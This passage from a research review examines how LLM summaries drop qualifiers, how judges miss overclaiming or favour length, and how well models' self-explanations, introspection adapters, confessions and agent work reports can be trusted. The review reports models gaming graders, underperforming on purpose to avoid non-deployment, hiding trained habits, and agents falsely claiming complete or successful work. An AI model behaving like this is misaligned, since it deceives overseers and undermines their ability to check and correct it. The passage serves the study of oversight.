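An odds ratio can make a difference sound larger than it is if readers take it for a ratio of probabilities. Suppose a fifth of the experts' summaries contained a generalized conclusion. The odds would be 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.85 gives odds of 1.21 for the models' summaries, or a share of 55%. The models' summaries would then be 2.7 times as likely as the experts' to contain one.

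The models also differed widely. Summaries of abstracts by three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the originals, while those by Llama 3.3 70B had about 39 times the originals' odds of overgeneralizing.

Asking for accuracy made overgeneralization worse overall. When the prompt told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 1.90 times those with a simple request for a summary. The number of DeepSeek summaries with generalized conclusions rose from 46 to 87 out of 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and its number fell from 31 to 24.

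Nobody has established why. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to telling people not to think of a pink elephant. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, suggest that models asked for accuracy respond by sounding certain, and so drop hedges and conditions. Their abstract presents this as a finding, but they had not yet run the experiment.

The coding measures how far a summary departs from its source, not how often it misleads readers. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence justified the wider claims. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as an overgeneralization, although many readers would barely notice it. By the same criteria, 54% of the original abstracts contained a generalized conclusion.

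All ten models date from early 2025 or earlier, and there seems to be no direct replication on current ones. Related work suggests the tendency persists. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated generic scientific conclusions higher than laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generics for reporting science, whereas the human respondents clearly did not.

Newer models also drop restrictions in mathematics, according to *Objects Without Morphisms* (2026). When Claude Opus 5 rewrote statements more abstractly, it kept the restriction in 6 of 12 cases where dropping it would make the statement false, but in only 1 of 8 where the wider statement would still be true of other objects. The samples are small, but if the pattern holds, the restrictions the model keeps are mostly those whose loss a fact-checker would catch.

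A summary can also repeat an exaggeration from its source. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields a language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. A summary based on such an abstract could be accurate about the abstract and still overstate the paper's result.

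### Placing a lost qualifier

In a hypothetical trial of 60 adults with mild disease, patients who took a drug improved more than those who took a placebo. A summary reports that "the drug works" and makes four other statements, all true. A doctor needs six facts: the result, the kind of patient it applies to, and the four facts in the other statements.

A grader who reads "the drug works" as a claim about patients in general will mark it false, so accuracy is 4/5. Only true statements can supply needed facts, so the summary now lacks both the result and the kind of patient, and the missing qualifier also lowers completeness to 4/6. Another grader may read the same words as a true report of the trial with a detail left out, which makes accuracy 5/5 and completeness 5/6.

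To prevent the double counting, the grader checks whether the source supports the statement as its intended reader would understand it. If it doesn't, the grader records an accuracy error and removes the result and its qualifier from the completeness count. If it does, the grader records the missing qualifier only as an omission.

| Wording and scoring | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| "The drug works", scored as false with no rule | 4/5 | 4/6 |
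| "The drug works", scored as an omission | 5/5 | 5/6 |
| "The drug works", scored as false under the rule | 4/5 | 4/4 |
| "In this trial, the drug worked", under the rule | 5/5 | 5/6 |

Under this rule, a summary that exaggerated five of its six facts could still get full marks for completeness on the sixth, so a researcher who uses the rule should also report how many facts it removed. The rule also depends on guessing how readers will understand vague wording. As Peters and Chin-Yee point out, "children like sweets" can mean some, most or all children. A specialist may assume that "the drug works" applies only to patients like those in the trial, while a patient with severe disease may not.

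Researchers have classified lost qualifiers differently. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, counts dropping a qualifier, or changing "may" to "will", as adding an unsupported claim. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) puts omitted hedges under a separate heading, "certainty calibration".

*CondRelBench* (Anuyah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses three labels: supported, not supported and not enough evidence. It labels a claim "not supported" if it contradicts its source and "not enough evidence" if it has only lost its condition. The difference is real, because a drug may well work in severe disease even though a trial didn't test it there. But it is still false to say that the trial showed a benefit for all patients.

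Even a single judge can classify such cases inconsistently. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 assess each of 774 incomplete reviews by AI agents eight times. The verdicts were unanimous for 705 reviews. For 43 of the other 69, they were split over whether the agent had claimed complete coverage or only failed to disclose the gap.

### Whether judges notice widened claims

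The most direct evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who made small edits to scientific claims and tested whether seven judges changed their verdicts. Some edits made a claim broader or more certain, while others changed only its format, style or word order. Three people labeled the pairs without knowing which version was the original. The researchers kept an overclaiming edit only if at least two of the three agreed that it claimed more than the evidence allowed.

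Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers used a cutoff to turn it into a verdict. They chose cutoffs that kept each judge's verdict the same for at least 90% of the harmless edits. Otherwise, a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have looked highly sensitive.

| Edit | Verdicts that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | 44.5 |
| Extension to another domain | 44.5 |
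| Condition removed | 37.9 |
| One observation restated as a general fact | 35.8 |
| Wider population | 29.9 |
| Intensifier added | 23.5 |
| Hedge removed | 21.0 |
| Harmless edits | 5.5 |

The judges caught some overclaiming but missed most of it. "The drug works" would both widen the population and drop a condition, and the judges changed their verdicts less than 40% of the time for either edit alone. They detected added certainty least often. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict on 56.1% of the overclaiming edits, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9.3%. Most of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so these rates may understate what the strongest current judges can do. A judge may also have lowered its score without crossing the cutoff for a changed verdict.

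Beyond this study, there is little direct evidence. *FACTWASH* (2026) tested judges on notes that an AI system stores for later use. In one set, the judge missed 14 of the 20 notes that a person had flagged as misleading. Its explanations show that it checked whether the "core fact" had survived but overlooked that hearsay had become fact. A stronger model missed fewer of the misleading notes but still missed some. The test used one prompt and two models.

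Anuyah and colleagues tested models on claims from medical papers, Reddit posts and synthetic paragraphs. Models often recognized a claim as supported when it kept its condition, but failed when the condition was removed or changed. Small models trained for a specific domain preserved the conditions best. Tests that delete whole facts can't supply the missing evidence, because an overgeneralization still gives the judge a statement to check.

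Mohammadi found that the choice of judge matters a great deal. In this small pilot from November 2026, two models answered three-part questions from reference material that covered only some of the parts. When told to use only that material, they rarely added new facts but sometimes strengthened its claims. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5".

Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge, flagged an added claim in 2% of one model's answers to covered parts and 8% of the other's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged one in 17% and 19% of the same answers. Sonnet was the stronger judge, but it agreed with Mohammadi's own labels on only 22 of 30 parts, compared with 20 for Haiku. After rereading the disagreements, Mohammadi concluded that Haiku had missed three strengthened answers, but also that three of Mohammadi's own flags were on close paraphrases.

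A checker can also be too strict. *SEVA* (2026) describes one that rejected the claim "to reduce emissions" as too broad when the source read "lowering greenhouse gas output", although the human label marked the claim as acceptable. Training had rewarded the checker more for naming a specific error than for approving a claim, so it tended to reject claims in uncertain cases.

### Padding in a test of judges

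*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, which tests judges separately on faithfulness (here meaning accuracy), completeness and conciseness. It contains 2,000 pairs of responses, all based on a supplied text. The judge has to pick the more faithful response in each pair. If the two are equally faithful, it has to pick the more complete one, and if they are also equally complete, the more concise one. Under this order, a shorter response can't win if it is less faithful.

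A model made some of the padded answers by inserting quotations from the source without changing the substance. Other pairs came from existing human ratings. The judge compared each pair in both orders and had to choose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Correct choices (%) | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | SFRJudge-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, answers to questions | 84.4 | 72.0 | 60.8 |
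| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2 | 50.4 | 54.8 |
| Completeness, answers to questions | 48.4 | 41.2 | 40.8 |
| Completeness, summaries | 63.7 | 60.6 | 53.4 |
| Conciseness, answers to questions | 15.3 | 20.4 | 44.7 |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0 | 26.2 | 36.1 |
| Overall | 55.3 | 51.9 | 51.4 |

OpenAI's o1 had the best overall score of the 20 judges, but its six results in the table average only about 50%. The overall score also covers a test of whether judges recognize when a model should decline to answer.

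The overall scores of o1 and SFRJudge-70B, a model trained specifically to judge answers, differ by less than four points. But o1 was far better at finding the more faithful answer to a question, while SFRJudge-70B was nearly three times as good at finding the more concise one.

Xu and colleagues suggest that judges' preference for long responses made conciseness harder to judge. Padded answers to questions averaged 281 tokens and concise ones 116. A score of 15.3% fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because favoring the first answer can also lower the score, and a judge that always did so would score zero. Telling judges to consider only conciseness helped somewhat.

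Judges also sometimes chose correctly for the wrong reason. For six judges that explained their choices, GPT-4o checked whether each correct choice rested on the right criterion. Counting only the choices that did lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average. Judges were right for the wrong reason more often on completeness and conciseness than on faithfulness. These judges are now old, so their exact scores are weak evidence about current ones.

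### Preference for length

More recent tests show that a preference for length is common but not universal. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Each judge's score is the share of its choices for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one. The score was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but -0.04 for GPT-4o and -0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When Soumik had truncated the shorter response, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 therefore rewarded completeness without rewarding padding.

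Soumik treated a tie as the correct verdict on the expanded pairs. Under ContextualJudgeBench's priorities, the shorter response should win if the two are equally faithful and complete. Claude Sonnet 4's slight preference for brevity is therefore a bias by Soumik's standard, but ContextualJudgeBench would require a stronger preference.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare news summaries of 200 science articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner, although the average difference between winner and loser was only 13 or 14 words. After the researchers made the models rewrite their summaries until nearly all were close to a tenth of the article's length, the longer summary won about 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since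 a longer summary can include more needed facts, but the study didn't score completeness, so it can't separate useful length from padding.

*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing responses with the same meaning. It tested judges that handle both images and text, and some strongly preferred the wordier version.

A benchmark can hide a judge's preference for longer responses or reward a preference for shorter ones. RewardBench, a widely used test, was meant to keep preferred responses from being longer than rejected ones. Chen and colleagues found that the preferred response was still longer in 40.3% of the released pairs. A judge that always chose the shorter response would be right on the other 59.7%, which beats chance, without reading either response.

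### Metrics that penalize harmless additions

A metric can also make the opposite error and treat harmless additions as false. Mohammadi labeled 20 responses by hand and scored them with the faithfulness metric from the RAGAS library, which measures the share of a response's statements that the supplied material supports. None of the responses got a perfect score, including five that Mohammadi had judged clean, and no cutoff separated the clean responses from the others. The metric counted anything the material did not state as unsupported, including advice, arithmetic on figures in the material, and the sentence "I don't have that information".

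Suppose the material gives a student's tuition as £12,000 and living costs as £9,000. A response states both figures, gives their total as £21,000, and says that it has no information on scholarships. By this method of counting, the response scores 2/4, but all four statements are true, so its accuracy should be 4/4. Parsimony covers whether the total and the remark about scholarships are needed, and a student would probably want both.

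The test was small, and one person wrote the rubric and labeled the responses. Mohammadi does not consider the result a flaw in RAGAS, which is meant to measure whether a response stays within its material. The metric is unsuitable when the material is incomplete and the right response is to say so. A developer who used this score to choose between models would favor one that silently skipped the scholarship question over one that told the student the answer was missing.

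## What models' reports about themselves get wrong and leave out

An overseer can also ask a model about itself. A *self-report* is a model's statement about its reasons, its dispositions or its conduct, and each of these needs a different check:

- *Reasons*: why the model gave a particular answer. A researcher can change part of the prompt and see whether the answer changes.
- *Dispositions*: how the model tends to behave, such as a habit it picked up in training. A researcher can train a known habit into a model and see whether the model reports it.
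- *Conduct*: what the model did on a task. A researcher can compare the report with the instructions and the finished work.

### Influence and mention

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how to check a model's stated reason. A model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and decides that Jordan did it to be helpful. The researcher then adds one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and asks again in a new conversation. The model now answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. As in the hint test, the changed answer shows that the added word influenced the model, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it. If the answer had stayed the same, a faithful explanation would not give the word as a reason.

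There are four possible cases:

| | The explanation mentions the factor | The explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The factor changed the answer | disclosed influence | hidden influence (incomplete) |
| The factor did not change the answer | false reason (unsound) | rightly left out |

The hint test covers only the top row. A model that mentioned every hint, whether or not it had used the hint, would get a perfect score. Cheah and colleagues instead use the correlation between influence and mention over all four cases. If *a* and *b* are the counts in the top row and *c* and *d* those in the bottom row, the correlation is

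φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

Suppose that an inserted word changes the answer in 50 of 100 prompts. Model A's explanations mention the word in 40 of those 50 cases and in 5 of the other 50. Model B's mention it in 45 and 10 cases, respectively. The correlation between the word's influence and its mention is 0.70 for both models, although A's explanations leave out ten influences and give five false reasons, while B's leave out five and give ten. An overseer who worries about hidden influences would prefer B, but the correlation doesn't show the difference.

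The four cases also treat influence as all or nothing. A word that raises the probability of an answer from 60% to 95% counts as having no influence, because the answer stays the same. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of each concept's effect and compared it with what the explanations implied. On questions about social stereotypes, some explanations left out the influence of bias, and on medical questions, some misstated which evidence had influenced the decision.

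### Training explanations to match the answer

Cheah and colleagues used the four cases to train two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The factor they inserted was either a single word or someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an influential factor or left out one that had no influence, and 0 otherwise. Half of the training cases involved a real influence, so a model that always mentioned the factor, or never did, would average only 0.5.

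| Model and insertion | Familiar datasets, before | Familiar datasets, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, single word | 0.05 | 0.54 | -0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen, single word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, opinion | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The correlations rose in every row, but what the models learned about single words barely carried over to new datasets. There is weak evidence of transfer between the two kinds of insertion. Llama scored 0.178 on one kind after training on the other, but the paper's text and results table differ on which kind was used for training.

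The software that detected mentions looked for forms of the inserted word, which makes some of the scores doubtful. In one published example, the word "smilingly" changed Qwen's answer from "yes" to "maybe". The untrained model explained that the smiling was new information, but the software recorded no mention. A version trained on opinions gave much the same explanation but used the word "smilingly", and the software counted it as a mention. In another example, Llama earned the reward for remarking that somebody would not worry about directions being "organized in a tutorially fashion". The remark contains the inserted word but doesn't present it as a reason for the answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from repeating the word.

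Cheah and colleagues caution that some of the gain may come from changes in the model's decisions, because they worked out which factors were influential from the original model and did not update this during training. The explanations also became shorter, especially when they did not mention the factor. That lowers the risk of giving a false reason, but it may remove context that an overseer needs.

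In a separate experiment, the models were trained to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They improved at this on familiar data but still failed to mention the insertion's influence when they explained their answers. A model may therefore be able to identify a factor that it leaves out of its explanation.

### Changing the answer to match the explanation

Luo and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and change the question instead. Their method has four steps:

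1. A second model lists the concepts in the question. For the two candidates for the nursing job, these include skills, age and gender.
2. The model under study answers and explains its answer, and the second model notes which concepts the explanation credits. Here it credits skills and age.
3. The second model rewrites the question without the uncredited concepts, so gender disappears.
4. The model under study answers the rewritten question in a new conversation, and the user receives only this answer and its explanation.

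Gender can no longer influence the decision, because it isn't in the model's input. This method changes the answer to fit the explanation, whereas Cheah and colleagues trained the explanation instead. A company can use the method to stop gender from affecting its next decision, but it doesn't help an investigator find out why the model rejected someone last month, because the explanation of that decision is as incomplete as before.

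Luo and colleagues tested the method on questions with a planted hint. The correlation between a concept's effect and how often explanations credited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. The method also scored 100% on the hint test, compared with 22.5% and 12.0% for the untreated models. That score is guaranteed because the method deletes any hint the explanation doesn't mention, so only acknowledged hints can still change the answer.

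The gains were smaller on questions about social stereotypes. The correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma but only from 0.78 to 0.79 for Qwen3.5-9B, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Qwen3.5-9B credited different concepts each time it answered the same question, so the method kept removing different concepts, and about as many new hidden influences appeared as the method eliminated. With the larger Qwen3.5-27B, the number of hidden influences fell from 12 to 6.

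Removal doesn't correct false reasons. If an explanation credits age when age had no effect, age stays in the question. Luo and colleagues therefore combined removal with an older technique that splits a question into parts and has the model answer each separately. For Qwen3.5-27B, this reduced the number of falsely credited concepts from 25 to 12. Removal can also delete something that should count. Luo and colleagues observe that hidden influences are often irrelevant to a good decision, but a model might fail to mention a nursing qualification because its importance seemed obvious.

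### What would have changed the answer

A model can also explain a decision by describing a case it would have decided differently. In an example from *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease, and might add that it would have predicted low risk if the pressure had been 110. This explanation is *valid* if the model does predict low risk when given the same patient with a pressure of 110 in a new conversation. It is *minimal* if no smaller change would have been enough to get that prediction.

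Suppose the model's prediction changes at 128. An explanation that gives 110 is valid, but a reader could wrongly conclude that 120 is still too high. One that gives 132 is invalid, because the model would still predict high risk. Validity is a form of accuracy. Minimality resembles parsimony in ruling out unnecessary changes, but it also determines how much the reader learns about the model's threshold.

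Mayne and colleagues tested seven models on simplified data about income, house prices and heart disease. They had each model judge every possible combination of features, so they knew where its decisions changed. When asked for a case with a different outcome, the models gave valid explanations about income 97% of the time on average. But across all three datasets, only 2.9% of the explanations gave the smallest sufficient change. OpenAI's o3 was always valid, partly because it chose extreme cases. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of the time it gave the largest house in the data, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

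When the researchers asked for the smallest change, validity on the income data fell to 36%. The share of explanations that found the smallest sufficient change rose to 14.9%, but no model exceeded 32% on this measure for any dataset. Most failures were changes too small to affect the decision.

The models' main difficulty was probably in predicting their own decisions. Unstable decisions don't explain these failures. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid explanations stayed invalid under every wording. The models could also reliably calculate the distance between two cases. The newest of these models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

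### Reporting a learned habit

A model's answers about its habits are harder to check, because a habit may appear only in rare circumstances. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe such habits. They made hundreds of copies of one model and trained a known habit into each, such as playing down fire risks or adding spelling mistakes when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that fits onto any of the copies, to make each copy describe its own habit when asked general questions about its behavior. In a final stage, they trained the adapter to make accurate descriptions more likely than invented ones.

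The adapter also worked on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that other researchers had trained to have hidden habits and not to admit them. An AI investigator identified the habit 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any one was right, so it could succeed even if the other nine were false. Like the hint test, this measures completeness for a single fact.

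Another model had learned dozens of related habits that exploit the biases of a *reward model*, a program that scores answers during training. It reported 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and two without it. An auditor who counted habits would record completeness of 31% with the adapter, even though the model never reported the goal that explained them all, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

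Shenoy and colleagues also found that the adapter produces a high rate of false reports of habits, especially on the original model, where many of the reported habits came from the adapter's training examples. When they tested it on two models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of answers reported some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar models that don't do this. The details were mostly wrong. Typical answers said that the model would answer certain questions incorrectly unless the user gave a password, and passwords of this kind were in the training examples.

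An independent test by Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found the same problem in a more severe form. They trained seven habits into copies of Qwen3-14B and tried an introspection adapter on each. The adapter reported the correct habit between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the habit and how they had trained it. Where it failed, it gave a wrong habit more than 95% of the time instead of reporting none. An auditor who didn't already know the answer could not tell these reports from the correct ones.

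Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method trains a separate adapter for each model. They compare the model's internal activity on its training data with its activity on ordinary prompts, and treat the average difference as a representation of the habit. They train the adapter to keep this difference active while the model answers general questions about itself. A further training term stops the model from displaying the habit instead of describing it, such as replying in French rather than reporting that it switches to French. The method detected all seven habits and roughly halved the rate of invented ones. However, it needs the model's training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

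### When accurate reports emerge

Some models learn to report a disposition without any training in self-report. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to make choices for 100 invented characters, each with hidden preferences, such as how much noise and price matter in a washing machine. The training data showed only which option each character would choose. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked how much weight each of five attributes had carried. A usable answer had to give all five weights, so every usable answer was complete and the test measured only accuracy.

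Atkinson and colleagues inferred each model's actual weights from its choices, then compared them with the character's true weights and with the weights the model reported. After 1,000 training steps, Qwen3-32B already chose well, with a correlation of 0.82 between its actual weights and the true ones. But the correlation between its actual and reported weights was only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report their weights accurately, and the reports of the 4B and 8B models were somewhat worse than chance. A Gemma model of similar size to Qwen3-32B also reported accurately, but without the delay.

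A model's report can be correct without coming from the process it describes, just as a model can cite a supporting document that it didn't use for its answer. Atkinson and colleagues call a report *faithful* if it matches the model's behavior and *grounded* if it also arises from what caused that behavior. To look for grounding, they measured how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 for 32 adapters that reported accurately and 0.08 for 32 that did not. The groups overlapped, so the measure can't show whether a particular model's report is grounded. Some accurate adapters had low similarity, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these may produce correct reports through an unrelated process.

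### Confessions

For conduct, the most prominent method is in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, a *confession*, after its main answer. The confession must contain:

- a list of every explicit and implicit instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have satisfied;
- an assessment of whether the answer satisfied each one;
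- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgment calls.

During training, a separate reward model scores the confession on how complete the list is, how accurate the assessment is and how well it covers uncertainties. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward from the cheating and also gains from the admission. OpenAI lists no criterion for parsimony.

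Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model shouldn't learn to deceive the second grader too. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the first grader with a trick. It gets more reward on average by cheating. Once it has cheated, however, it can easily show the second grader how the trick worked. If the second grader accepts this admission more than 50% of the time, but a false denial only 50% of the time, admitting the trick gets more reward.

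OpenAI tested this with a grader that was bad at counting words. The task was to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The grader became worse at detecting failures in the main answers. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but the share of failures that the model confessed still rose to nearly 100%.

The argument is less convincing for violations that are hard to find. A grader can easily check an admission that points to a particular trick, but it has to examine the whole answer to check a claim that nothing went wrong. Leaving a violation out of a confession is also an omission, and judges in other tests detected omissions far less often than false statements. If the grader doesn't notice the omission, training can't discourage it.

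### Joint and conditional miss rates

OpenAI's main result is that, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model violated an instruction and failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases. This is a *joint* rate, because it counts unconfessed violations as a share of all cases, including those with no violation. An overseer who wants to know how often the model admits a violation needs the *conditional* rate, the share of violations that it fails to confess:

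joint miss rate = share of cases with a violation × conditional miss rate.

In an invented example, a model performs 1,000 tasks, commits a violation in 170 of them and fails to confess 44. The joint rate is 44/1,000, or 4.4%, but the conditional rate is 44/170, or 26%. If the model had committed only 44 violations and confessed none, the joint rate would still be 4.4%.

The actual conditional rates varied from test to test. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that the model confessed at least half of its violations in 11 of 12 tests, so in the remaining one it missed more than half. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* gives a confession rate of nearly 90% for some tests of cheating. The fullest figures are for five tests of *hallucination*, in which the model could invent facts:

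| Share of all answers (%) | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2 | 2.9 |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0 | 42.2 |

These figures add up to 95.3%, and the article doesn't explain the rest. The model hallucinated in 42.1% of all answers and failed to confess in 2.9%, so it missed about 7% of its hallucinations. It did not hallucinate in 53.2% of all answers but confessed anyway in 11.0%, a false-alarm rate of 21%. On these tests, false confessions were a bigger problem than missed ones, and more than a fifth of all confessions were false.

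The share of confessions that are false would be much higher if hallucinations were rare. If the model hallucinated in 100 of 10,000 answers and the two conditional rates stayed the same, it would make about 93 true confessions and about 2,050 false ones. False confessions may well be less common on easy questions, but a rate measured on tests designed to provoke failure doesn't show how reliable a confession is in ordinary use.

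### What confessions miss

OpenAI attributes almost all the missed violations to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realized it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deception, but it makes confessions less useful as a second check, since the misunderstanding that caused a violation can also keep the model from reporting it. The tests gave the model opportunities to misbehave in its answers but were not designed to give it a reason to hide this in its confession, so they are weak evidence about a model that has such a reason.

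Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state that it had failed an objective, where previously it had often been unsure. Training made little difference when the model had not misbehaved, so it did more than make the model readier to confess in general. The judges that caught more omissions, by contrast, did so only by also flagging more sound notes.

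Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. The model sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. In most of the cases counted as misses, it admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%. These confessions were accurate about what the model did but incomplete about its reasons.

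The fixed format can also leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues point out that a model might answer every question in the form honestly while its chain of thought reveals something the form doesn't cover. They gave a monitor the model's confession, its chain of thought or both, and measured how well it detected properties of the model's behavior. Many of the tests concerned the influence of a hint or a bias, which is not a violation. The monitor often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, although confessions sometimes helped.

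## Which failure costs an overseer most

An overseer who suspects that a model's reports are unfaithful has to decide what to look for first, because checking statements takes time away from searching for omissions. One answer is to always look for omissions first.

### The argument that omission is worse

Singhvi (2026), in *Asymmetric Risks of Unfaithful Reasoning*, a February post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a monitor reading a model's chain of thought is worse off when the reasoning omits a factor that influenced the output than when it adds one that didn't. In Singhvi's terms, an addition lowers the signal-to-noise ratio, but an omission reduces it to zero. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant because of her gender. If its reasoning lists gender alongside four factors that played no part, the monitor has one true clue among five. If it lists only the other four, the monitor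 has none.

The argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and it assumes that the monitor relies only on explicit mentions of an influence. But an unmentioned influence can still shape the reasoning, so a monitor might notice that the model dismissed a strong applicant for a weak reason. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported experiments suggesting that chains of thought might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, even if they don't always contain everything relevant. An omission gives a monitor less evidence, but a monitor that can use indirect clues may still detect the influence.

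Singhvi also concedes that additions can mislead someone comparing two models. If both act on the same harmful factor, but one states it plainly and the other lists it among other plausible factors, the second may look less harmful. An overseer could then choose the wrong model even though neither omitted anything.

The argument is weaker for reports on conduct, where added material can mislead the reader as well as create noise. A remark about folder names only takes up space, but a false claim that a backup succeeded leads the reader to the wrong conclusion. How much harm the false claim does depends on whether the overseer can check it.

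### Reports with a log to check against

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared reports with logs in 5,115 coding-agent sessions. The reports made 20,641 claims, or about four each, and on average referred to only 9.4% of the actions in the log. An overseer can therefore check the claims in a typical report by looking up four things, but to find an omission they have to go through the other nine tenths of the log and decide whether each action mattered.

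Most of those unmentioned actions probably didn't matter. In sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of unmentioned actions was only about 1.6 percentage points higher. So the amount a report omits is a poor guide to whether it omits something important.

AI judges also find false statements more easily than omissions. In the tests by Fox and colleagues, the Gemini judge flagged 90.9% of clinical notes with an added or altered fact, but 19.9% of those with an omission.

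Suppose 50 reports contain a false statement, another 50 contain an omission, and Gemini's rates apply. The judge would miss about 5 of the false statements and 40 of the omissions. A missed false statement would have to do about nine times as much harm as a missed omission for the two kinds of failure to do equal harm in total.

Checking also raises the share of omissions among the errors that remain. In this example, omissions account for half of the faulty reports before the check and nine tenths of those that get through. Chen and colleagues describe the same shift after review in answer keys written by models. In a deployment with 43,227 scored items, omissions outnumbered other errors in the answer keys by ten to one, although this figure relies on judges' verdicts rather than known correct answers.

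A log doesn't make every false statement easy to find. About a third of the claims in the coding agents' reports were about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed". *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* describes these as the claims that a reader most needs to check and that a log of actions is least able to confirm. Testing the finished program helps, but *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report can misdescribe what the agent observed, or why a fix works, even when the task succeeded.

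An omission, however, can be easy to find if the overseer knows in advance what the agent had to do. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, agents had to review a set of files and left at least one entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs were misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. A simple program could catch either case by comparing the required files with the files the agent opened.

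Studies that rely on user complaints are likely to underestimate omissions, because users can't complain about an omission they never learn of. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes earlier work by Tang and colleagues, who identified reporting problems from conversations in which developers corrected an agent or objected to what it said.

### Reports that the overseer has to trust

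Without a log, an overseer can't look up whether a statement is true, which is the main way to catch a false one. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians who missed omissions and factual errors about equally often in AI-drafted messages were working without a source document. If both kinds of failure are equally likely to go unnoticed, which one is worse for an overseer depends on how much harm each does.

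A false reassurance can do more harm than silence because it removes a reason for caution. In an invented example, a server's backup fails on 5% of nights. When it fails, the agent's report admits this 50% of the time, doesn't mention the backup 30% of the time, and falsely states that it worked 20% of the time. When the backup works, the report states this 60% of the time and otherwise doesn't mention it. The probability that the backup failed is then:

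- if the report doesn't mention the backup: (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.40) = 3.8%;
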